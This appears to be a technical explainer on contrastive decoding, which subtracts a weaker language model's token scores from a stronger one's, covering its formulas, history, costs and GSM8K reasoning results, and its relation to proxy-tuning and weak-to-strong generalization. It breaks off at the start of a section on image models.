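# Contrastive decoding with a weaker and a stronger model: steering reasoning without training, and its relation to weak-to-strong generalization

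## Next-token scores, checkpoints and decoding

Contrastive decoding generates text with two language models, a stronger and a weaker one. At every step it compares the scores that the two models give each possible next word and shifts the stronger model's choice toward words that it scores higher than the weaker model does. The weaker model may be a smaller relative of the stronger one, an earlier version of it, or a degraded copy. Neither model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) change.

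Much of the interest in contrastive decoding is in mathematics and programming problems, where a model writes out a long solution and a program can check the answer. Weak-to-strong generalization also pairs a weak model with a strong one, but it trains the strong model on labels produced by the weak one.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn the sequence into a list of numbers that encodes the whole context. A final layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights and adds an offset to produce a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

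The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to using language models as annotators, gives the standard formula for the probability of a token t with logit z(t):

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

The sum is over all tokens u in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the user chooses. We set T = 1 for now.

Suppose a model is factoring a number and only two tokens are possible, "3" with a logit of 2 and "7" with a logit of 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so softmax gives "3" a probability of 73% and "7" a probability of 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(2 − 1), or 2.72. Logits of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. Each unit of difference multiplies the ratio by 2.72, so a difference of three gives odds of about 20 to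 1.

The same arithmetic works between models. Suppose a weaker model gives both tokens a logit of 1.5, and so a probability of 50% each. Subtracting its logits from the first model's leaves +0.5 for "3" and −0.5 for "7". The difference between these is 1, so the first model's odds on "3" are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 times the weaker model's even odds. Subtracting logits therefore divides odds. Papers in this area switch between differences of logits and logarithms of probability ratios. At each position in the text, the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax cancels it. Both models must use the same vocabulary so that every token has a score from each.

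### Choosing a token

Decoding is the rule that picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest probability. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that its main weakness is that it misses very probable continuations that follow a less probable first token.

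Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature sets how random the draw is. In the two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the logits and raises the probability of "3" from 73% to 88%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 62%. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

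Evaluations of long solutions now mostly use sampling instead of greedy decoding. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on training its reasoning models, reports that greedy decoding made long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary a lot between saved versions of a model. DeepSeek instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95.

### Chain-of-thought and the cost of one token

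Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out their intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before the answer. For example, if a parking lot has three cars and two more arrive, a model asked for the total might write that there were three cars, two more came, and 3 + 2 = 5 before giving its answer. Reasoning models write very long chains-of-thought; DeepSeek allowed its models up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

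Longer solutions are riskier because every token becomes part of the context for all later ones, and the model cannot delete what it has written. If each of 1,000 tokens had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, only 37% of solutions would succeed. In practice, the risk varies far more between tokens, and most of it is concentrated in a few of them.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured how each token in a solution changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer. They took one solution per problem from each of seven small open models, generated 64 new continuations at each token, and counted how many reached the right answer. A "cliff token" is one at which this success rate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 in place of the 3,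 most continuations from there failed, and it answered 22 instead of 25.

They then took incorrect solutions and restarted generation either just before or just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, 60% of restarts from before the token reached the right answer, compared with 23% from after it. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since the researchers selected these tokens because success rates drop at them. The size of the recovery is more informative because it shows that the model could solve these problems but went wrong at one identifiable point. *Critical Tokens Matter* reported something similar in 2024 under a stricter definition, and found such a token in each of 100 incorrect solutions by Llama3-8B.

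Solutions often recover from a cliff token. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. In one such solution, the success rate fell to 0.16, then rose back to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and redid its arithmetic.

How much decoding can help depends on the kind of cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B, 52.8% of cliff tokens were randomly sampled when another token scored higher, compared with only 4.8% of all its tokens. Greedy decoding would have avoided those particular choices. Qwen3-8B, however, gave 47.9% of its cliff tokens a probability above 99%, and adjusting the randomness does little to avoid those.

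### Majority voting

Another way to deal with fragile solutions is to sample many of them and take the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 solutions per question in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The idea is that sound solutions can differ in their steps and still reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, another set of grade-school problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The accuracy of the much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

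They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave the solution. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong solutions very similar probabilities.

Voting requires answers that can be matched against each other, and generating 40 solutions takes roughly 40 times as much compute as generating one. Voting is still a strong baseline. It raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in the DeepSeek report, from 77.9% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students.

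### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save many, but most companies publish only the last. The Allen Institute for AI also released the intermediate checkpoints and the data for its whole Olmo 3 model family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so its training stages make a convenient example.

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token of ordinary text. Olmo 3 saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and then by long documents. The result is a base model.
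- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training on example responses. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, these included long written-out reasoning. A further step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse responses.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards correctness.

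DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RLVR. For each question, the model sampled 16 solutions, and a rule-based checker scored them, mainly on the final answer. The training algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each solution's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and only correctness counts, each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps.

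Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives every token in a solution the same credit. It therefore penalizes a correct step if a later mistake spoils the answer, and rewards a wrong step if the model recovers.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares checkpoints across several open models, reports that the developers of Apertus 1.5 ran reinforcement learning before DPO, while one version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Developers can also save many checkpoints within a single stage. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) saved one after each of 500 RLVR steps. Any two checkpoints from such a run are easy to contrast because they share an architecture and normally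 a vocabulary.

### What "training-free" means

Papers often use "training-free" for methods that compare two models' scores, meaning that running the method changes no weights. Somebody still had to train the models, which can be expensive. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. The label fits best when both models already exist for other reasons, as with two published checkpoints. Running the method also takes extra compute, since a separate weak model must process every token alongside the strong one.

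In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use an old checkpoint's logits during training instead of at decoding time. They mix them with the current model's logits as λ × strong + (1 − λ) × weak, with λ between 0 and 1, and train the mixture to predict the correct token. Adding the weak scores rather than subtracting them makes the old checkpoint's mistakes more probable in the mixture, so training pushes harder against them. They discard the weak model after training, so the improved model takes no more compute to run than before.

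### What the weak model contributes

A weak model can help a strong one in at least three ways, and the literature often runs them together.

Contrastive decoding subtracts the weaker model's next-token scores from the stronger model's. This steers the output away from tokens the weaker model prefers, without changing either model's weights.

Tuning a small model changes its logits, and adding that change to the logits of a larger, untuned model can give the larger model the effect of tuning without altering its weights. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) calls this proxy-tuning; logit transfer is a more general name.

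**A weak model's answers can be used as labels to train a stronger model.** *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this method, and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) summarizes the procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels. They also separately fine-tune the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Unlike contrastive decoding, this method changes the strong model's weights, and the strong model is trained partly on the weak model's errors.

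Some of the confusion is algebraic. The sum in logit transfer is

large + (small tuned − small untuned)

and one can regroup it as

small tuned + (large − small untuned).

Proxy-tuning can also be read as contrasting a large and a small pretrained model and applying the result to a small tuned one, as *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* notes. The terminology adds to the confusion, because contrastive decoding papers call the strong model the "expert", whereas in proxy-tuning the "expert" is the small tuned model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) follows the proxy-tuning usage, with a one-billion-parameter "expert" steering a model eight times its size.

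Other work spans these categories. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a tuned and an untuned small model to rank pieces of text sampled from a large frozen model. They call this an instance of weak-to-strong generalization, although the large model is never trained. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses contrastive decoding with weak models to generate text, then trains a strong model on it. With any of these papers, it helps to check whether the strong model's weights change and whether the weak model's scores are added or subtracted.

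### Measuring accuracy over several samples

Because sampling is random, one attempt per problem gives a noisy score, particularly on a contest like AIME with 30 problems a year. Researchers therefore generate k solutions to each problem and report avg@k, the share that are correct, averaged over all problems. It estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, and a larger k makes the estimate steadier without raising its expected value. *N-GRPO* (2026) reports the same quantity as Mean@32, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports it as pass@1.

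Pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of k solutions is correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this chance as 1 − (1 − p)^k for a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. On a two-problem test, a model that always solves the first problem and never the second scores 50% on both avg@32 and pass@32. A model that solves each problem one time in ten scores 10% on avg@32 and 97% on pass@32.

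In practice p is unknown, and plugging an estimate of it into the formula gives biased results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual correction. Generate n solutions, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

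where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct solution out of four, pass@2 comes to 50%, while the plug-in formula would give 44%.

Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognize the correct solution. Chen and colleagues' Codex-S, a model for writing code, solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples, and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. It solved only 44.5% when they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, so most of the gain from the extra samples depended on the tests.

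The best decoding settings can also differ between the two measures. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps only when one correct sample is enough. A method that concentrates probability on a model's most likely solutions may therefore raise avg@k and lower pass@k. Very large values of k also distort pass@k, because flawed reasoning has more chances to reach the right answer by luck. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32 for that reason.

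## How subtracting a weaker model's scores changes the next token

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave contrastive decoding the form that many later papers use. For every token in the vocabulary, it computes

(1 + β) × strong logit − β × weak logit

which one can regroup as

strong logit + β × (strong logit − weak logit).

The contrast strength, β, sets how much of the difference between the two models' scores to add to the strong model's scores, and β = 0 leaves the strong model's scores unchanged. A filter called the plausibility mask removes tokens to which the strong model assigns very low probability, and α sets how strict the filter is.

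### One decoding step

The following example shows one decoding step for a vocabulary of four tokens, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the values O'Brien and Lewis used in most of their experiments.

1. Run both models on the same text. Each returns a logit for every token.
2. Apply the mask, which keeps a token only if the strong model gives it at least α times the probability of the top token. The cutoff here is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so token D drops out. In terms of logits, the mask drops every token more than 2.3 below the top one, since log 0.1 = −2.3.
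3. Compute the contrastive score of each remaining token.
4. Choose a token from these scores, by greedy decoding or by sampling.
5. Append the chosen token to the context of both models and repeat.

| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Strong ÷ weak | Contrastive score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | −0.57 | 0.52 |
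| C | 0.099 | 0.0999 | 0.99 | −2.32 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10.00 | masked | 0 |

The scores in the table use log probabilities as logits. Both models rank A first, but the weak model gives it a much larger lead, so subtracting the weak model's scores changes the choice to B at any β above about 0.22. This calculation doesn't show that B is the better token. The method rests only on the assumption that the strong model's differences from the weak one tend to be improvements.

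### The same rule in probabilities

Because logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant, exponentiating the contrastive score gives, up to a common factor,

p_strong × (p_strong / p_weak)^β

and dividing by the sum over all remaining tokens turns these values into probabilities. For B the value is 0.40 × √2 = 0.566, for A it is 0.423 and for C 0.099. They add up to 1.087, which gives the last column of the table.

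As β approaches 0, the factor in brackets approaches 1, leaving only the strong model's probability. As β grows, the ratio matters more, and in the limit all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, however low its probability under the strong model.

If the two models assign identical probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every token and nothing changes. If the weak model is so poor that it gives every token the same probability, the rule reduces to p_strong^(1 + β), which is ordinary sampling at a lower temperature (0.67 for β = 0.5). Some of the gain over plain sampling could therefore come from reduced randomness, so a fair comparison includes greedy decoding or sampling at a lower temperature.

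### What the mask does

Without the mask, ranking the four tokens by their ratio would pick D, even though the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.001. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method and the mask, reports a real case in which the strong model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio was the highest in the vocabulary.

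The opposite problem arises with easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Their log-probabilities differed by only 0.0006, so bad continuations scored higher. The mask solves this too, because it removes every competitor when the strong model is confident enough. When Li and colleagues removed the mask, the output was unusable. Its score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

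These failures come from ranking by the ratio alone, as the 2022 version did. The later rule keeps the strong model's probability as a factor, which makes the mask less critical. In the example, D would beat B without a mask only if β exceeded 3.7. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that results hardly depend on α while β stays below 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) left the mask out of their experiments in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*. The mask is still useful when sampling long solutions. At β = 0.5 with no mask, the probability of D would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a thousand-token solution offers many chances to draw such a token.

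The mask also limits what contrastive decoding can fix. At α = 0.1, it removes every token whose probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. When the strong model gives one token more than 91%, only that token remains, so subtracting the weak model's scores can't change the choice. Ko and colleagues found that almost half of the cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B's solutions were near-certain, and contrastive decoding with this mask would not have changed those.

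### How the formula developed

The subtraction goes back to maximum mutual information, an objective that speech recognition researchers used in the 1980s. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, applied it to chatbots. Their system, trained on film subtitles, answered almost everything with phrases like "I don't know", because such replies are fairly likely after any message. Four stock phrases made up 32% of its output. They therefore scored each reply by

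log p(reply given the message) − λ log p(reply)

so that a reply lost points for being likely regardless of the message. At λ = 1 this is the mutual information between message and reply.

The second term penalized fluent language along with dull language, so the system began to choose ungrammatical replies. The researchers fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. On film dialogue, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with the real reply, from 1.28 to 1.74 and more than tripled the share of distinct words. When asked "How much time do you have here?", the original system answered "I don't know" and the new one answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir."

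Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, took the difference between two additional models instead. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on comments that human raters had marked as toxic and another on non-toxic comments. They then computed

base logit + α × (non-toxic logit − toxic logit)

where α is the strength of the adjustment and has nothing to do with a mask. At α = 2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to between 12% and 13%. Fine-tuned models with 124 million parameters did as well as ones with 774 million. Before adding the difference, the researchers cut the base model's unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, which did the job that the plausibility mask does now.

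They also tried replacing the non-toxic model with the base model. The sum then becomes (1 + α) × base − α × toxic, which is the rule O'Brien and Lewis used two years later, with the toxic model here acting as the weak one. This worked less well than the full method. The chance of toxic output fell only to 19%, and the text was less varied and much less fluent. Subtracting a negative model to steer toward positive sentiment did even worse. On prompts that normally led to negative text, only 4% of continuations were positive, compared with 36% for the full method.

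Li, Holtzman and colleagues dropped the fine-tuning. They reasoned that the typical faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are more common in small ones, so an ordinary small model can serve as the one to subtract. Their score was

log p_strong − log p_weak

for tokens that passed the mask. They paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small (about 100 million), and versions of OPT with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters with one of 125 million. Each pair continued the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction for 256 tokens. The researchers used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, and let the weak model see only the last token of the prompt, so that it would lose the thread more easily.

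Human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. On fluency, the ratio was 1.4, and the raters preferred nucleus sampling for stories by GPT-2 XL. MAUVE scores also rose slightly, for example from 0.92 to 0.94 on news with the largest model.

A wider gap in size between the two models gave better text, up to a point. With a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the weak model, MAUVE dropped to 0.73 because the trigram model's mistakes were too unlike the strong model's. On summarization, subtracting a small summarization model's scores did worse than ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues suggested that future work contrast an early checkpoint with a late one, which a later section discusses.

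The human ratings show an improvement over sampling, but another method may have been better still. A month later, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding For Open-ended Text Generation* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses only one model and penalizes tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens. Raters preferred the text from contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons, although contrastive decoding had higher MAUVE scores. Su co-invented contrastive search, and the comparison covered only GPT-2 XL, but it is still a reason to give less weight to the MAUVE results.

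O'Brien and Lewis then put the strong model's score back into the sum and made β adjustable. They apply the rule directly to logits, and the factor (1 + β) keeps the combined scores on roughly the same scale as the original ones, so the user can set the contrast with β and the randomness with the temperature independently. They were mainly interested in reasoning problems, which the next section covers.

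Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, using Llama 2 models with 70 and 7 billion parameters. The 2022 version did better on Wikipedia text and programming problems. The 2023 version did slightly better on grade-school mathematics, and on those problems it was also less sensitive to the choice of α and β, which makes it easier to use.

### Matching the papers' symbols

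α and β mean different things in different papers, and some versions of the rule use neither. The table converts each version to the β used here. Two versions count as equivalent if they rank tokens in the same order.

| Source | Rule as published | Equivalent β | Symbol for the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | log p(reply given message) − λ log p(reply) | λ / (1 − λ) | none |
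| Liu and colleagues, 2021, without the non-toxic model | (1 + α) × base − α × toxic | α | none (top-p instead) |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | log p_strong − log p_weak | infinite | α |
| O'Brien and Lewis | (1 + β) × strong − β × weak | β | α |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | (1 + α) log p_strong − α log p_weak | α | β |

The survey *Beyond Tokens* by Wang and colleagues also uses α for the strength. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) write the rule as strong − weak / T, where T is a temperature for the weak model. This corresponds to β = 1 / (T − 1), so T = 3 means β = 0.5, and a larger T means a weaker contrast. The scores are also smaller than O'Brien and Lewis's by a factor of 1 + β, so sampling from them at the same temperature is more random.

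In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues set the weak model's temperature to 0.5 for GPT-2, which doubles its logits and makes the rule strong − 2 × weak. No β reproduces this setting, because the β version always gives the weak model a smaller weight than the strong one. This heavier subtraction is probably part of the reason why removing the mask was so damaging. O'Brien and Lewis report that even equal weights gave worse results than a smaller weight on the weak model.

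### Requirements

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which uses O'Brien and Lewis's version of contrastive decoding, includes a shared vocabulary in its definition of the method. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, but the two models need not come from the same developer. Li, Holtzman and colleagues successfully paired GPT-J with GPT-2 small, which different organizations had trained on different data, because both models split text into tokens the same way.

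The user also needs the models' scores, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide. Partial access to the scores can be enough. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step, so *DExperts* restricted the choice to those tokens. The chance of toxic output still fell from 52% to 11%.

### Running cost

O'Brien and Lewis estimated the extra computation for a strong model with 65.2 billion parameters and a weak one with 1.5 billion. The computation in a forward pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the weak model adds 1.5 / 65.2, or 2.3%. Contrastive decoding also produced solutions about 1% longer, which brings the total increase to 3.25%, a small fraction of what majority voting requires.

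The weak model can add much more time than its size suggests, because a small model does not run faster in proportion to its size. Liu, Dong and colleagues timed three pairs on one Nvidia H200 processor. With Llama models of 8 and 1 billion parameters, a pass took 7.0 milliseconds for the strong model and 3.8 for the weak one. The weak model added 55% to the computing time per token, although it is about an eighth of the size. For Qwen3 models with 8 and 1.7 billion parameters, the increase was 77%. The overall slowdown for the Llama pair was smaller than these timings suggest. On grade-school problems, the strong model alone ran 1.27 times as fast as the two together.

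When both models had 8 billion parameters, their passes took 7.2 and 7.3 milliseconds, so adding the weak model doubled the computing time. It also doubles the memory needed for the weights. Both increases are normal when the two models are checkpoints of one model. The user could generate two ordinary solutions to each problem with about the same computation, so the natural baseline is voting or some other use of extra samples.

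Speculative decoding recovers some of the time spent running a second model. A fast model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and a rule for accepting or rejecting them keeps the output distribution unchanged. Yuan and colleagues used the weak model to draft, since it has to run anyway, and checked the drafts against the contrastive probabilities. They calculated a 3.3-fold speed-up on grade-school mathematics, assuming that a pass of the weak model takes 5% as long as a pass of the strong model.

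Liu, Dong and colleagues measured a much smaller speedup. Across their three pairs, each with an 8-billion-parameter strong model, this approach averaged 1.05 to 1.43 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding, and was slower on some tasks. Their weak models took far more than 5% of the strong model's time. A weak model is also poorly suited to drafting because it proposes the tokens that the subtraction penalizes, and its drafts fail more often as β rises.

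A third, very small network, trained to imitate the strong model, then drafted the tokens in place of the weak model, which was used only in the check. This raised the average speed-up to between 1.65 and 1.95 times. But the same drafter gives an even larger speed-up when the strong model is used alone. On grade-school problems with the Llama pair, the strong model with the drafter was about 1.46 times as fast as contrastive decoding with the drafter, compared with 1.27 times without it.

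## Whether the subtraction improves reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis were the first to apply contrastive decoding to reasoning, and theirs is still the most thorough test. Their strong models were the original LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The weak model was a 1.5-billion-parameter LLaMA that Meta had trained on the same data. Each prompt contained eight examples with chain-of-thought reasoning. Except where noted, the experiments used greedy decoding with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

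### Results on grade-school mathematics

On GSM8K, a moderate contrast raised the accuracy of all four models (in percent):

| Contrast strength | 7B model | 13B model | 30B model | 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no contrast) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The 65B model's gain of 5.8 points at β = 0.5 is about three times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since all four model sizes improved.

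The gain depends on β, most of all for the largest model. At β = 1, the 30B model still gained 6.8 points over decoding without contrast, but the 65B model lost 6.4, so a β that helps one model can hurt a larger one. O'Brien and Lewis found that a heavy penalty does more harm when the two contrasted models are further apart in ability.

LLaMA-65B's best score, 57.7, was higher than those of PaLM-540B (56.5), Llama 2 (56.8) and GPT-3.5 (57.1). This ranking means little, because the lead over GPT-3.5 is eight problems, GPT-3.5 had five worked examples in its prompt instead of eight, and 57.7 is the best result from three settings tried on the test itself.

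### Results on other tasks

Gains on the other mathematics tests were smaller and less consistent. On word problems, the 65B model improved from 67.2 to 71.9 on ASDiv and from 33.3 to 36.9 on AQuA, but fell from 69.1 to 67.8 on SVAMP. On MATH, which is much harder, it fell from 10.6 to 10.3, while the 30B model gained 1.2 points and the two smaller models lost slightly. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies skills the strong model has learned better than the weak one, so it can't help with problems that are too hard for both.

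Contrastive decoding often lowered accuracy on commonsense questions. On CommonsenseQA, the 7B, 13B and 30B models lost between 1.9 and 3.6 points, and the 65B model lost 0.4. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, two models gained and two lost. The largest change was a gain of 2.0 points for the 65B model.

O'Brien and Lewis also used the contrastive score to rank the given answers to multiple-choice questions, without any written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on most benchmarks, with two exceptions. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, it rose from 84.2 to 87.4, and to 88.0 with β = 1. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, it rose from 56.1 to 59.5.

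Contrastive decoding reduced accuracy on factual recall, from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA and from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA answer key is incomplete, so O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that about half were right. Adjusting for this raises the TriviaQA scores to roughly 85.8 without contrastive decoding and 83.7 with it, which still leaves a gap of about two points.

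The gains are therefore mostly on word problems that the strong model can already partly solve. They are largest on GSM8K, the test that later papers cite most, so a reader who knows only that result will expect too much on other tests.

### What changed in the solutions

O'Brien and Lewis read the answers to 100 GSM8K problems and sorted the wrong ones by their main error to find out which mistakes contrastive decoding removes.

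| Main fault | Greedy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstood problem | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| All wrong answers | 54 | 52 |

The paper concludes that contrastive decoding is worse at arithmetic and better at logical reasoning, but the sample is too small to support this. The four extra arithmetic errors could easily be chance. The two methods also differ by only two wrong answers in this sample, compared with 5.8 points over the whole test, so the sample doesn't show most of the gain that the analysis is meant to explain.

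A separate test supports part of the conclusion. The researchers had all four models complete plain multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits. The contrast lowered accuracy at every model size, but by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. It seems safe to conclude that the contrast does not improve calculation, but drops this small are only weak evidence that it damages it.

The evidence on copying comes from a much larger sample of 26,000 solutions, in which those from contrastive decoding repeated fewer words from the question. The solutions were about as long as before (217 characters on average, compared with 215) and followed the format of the worked examples about as often (95.6% and 95.2%). This rules out longer answers and tidier formatting as explanations. It is still unclear whether copying less makes a solution better or whether better solutions simply copy less.

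### Which weak models help

The choice of weak model matters as much as β. These are the GSM8K scores of LLaMA-65B with different weak models, all at β = 0.5:

| Weak model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5B | 56.8 |
| 7B, after 130 billion tokens of training | 57.0 |
| 7B, after 300 billion tokens | 56.8 |
| 7B, fully trained on 1.3 trillion tokens | 49.9 |
| 65B itself, with incorrect worked examples | 52.0 |

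The three 7B models differ only in how long Meta trained them. Used as the weak model, the 7B model helped as much as the 1.5B one when it was 10% or 23% trained, but did slight harm when fully trained. The weak model therefore has to be bad enough at the task, which can result from less training as well as small size. O'Brien and Lewis did not pursue the early checkpoints further because results might depend on the order of the training data, but they noted that contrasting with an early checkpoint exaggerates what a model learns late in training.

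The last row shows an attempt to do without a second model. The researchers put wrong solutions from the 7B model in the 65B model's prompt as worked examples, hoping that the 65B model would imitate them. It mostly didn't, and scored 41.3 by itself with the wrong examples, compared with 51.2 with correct examples and 13.5 with no written reasoning. Subtracting this version gained only one point, probably because it was still too good.

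The contrast also needs a chain of thought. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the reasoning from the worked examples, so that the model answered directly, both methods scored much lower and the contrast gave no consistent gain. As with the result on MATH, they explain that subtracting one model from the other yields nothing useful if neither can do the task.

"Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports one short test outside the LLaMA family. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL rose from 16.4% to 17.4% on GSM8K when contrasted with an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model. That gain is about 13 problems, which is within the noise, and GSM8K was part of FLAN-T5's training data.

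### Whether the subtraction causes the gain

Contrastive decoding reorders tokens, usually makes the choice of token less random, and removes unlikely tokens with a plausibility mask. Either of the last two effects can raise accuracy even without the weak model.

This objection doesn't apply to most of the scores above, because they compare greedy decoding with and without the subtraction. The mask never removes the strong model's top token, and a lower temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. Neither can alter a greedy solution, so the 5.8-point gain must come from the subtraction. An arbitrary reordering would not have done as well, since subtracting the fully trained 7B model also reordered tokens but lowered the score.

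For single samples from LLaMA-65B at a temperature of 0.7, the contrast raised accuracy by 6.5 points, from 44.6% to 51.1%. That is about the same as plain greedy decoding, which scores 51.0% without a weak model.

O'Brien and Lewis also tested the mask alone, by setting β = 0 and keeping α = 0.1. The mask helped when they drew a single sample, as expected of anything that moves sampling closer to greedy decoding. When they took a majority vote over many samples, the full method helped but the mask alone did not, so the improvement came from the subtraction, at least for this model and this test.

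### The critique from image models

The results are less encouraging for models that take images as input. These models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. To reduce this, researchers run the model twice, once normally and once on a damaged input, such as a noisy image or a prompt with a misleading instruction, and subtract the second set of scores from the first. The damaged input is supposed to make the model more likely to invent objects.

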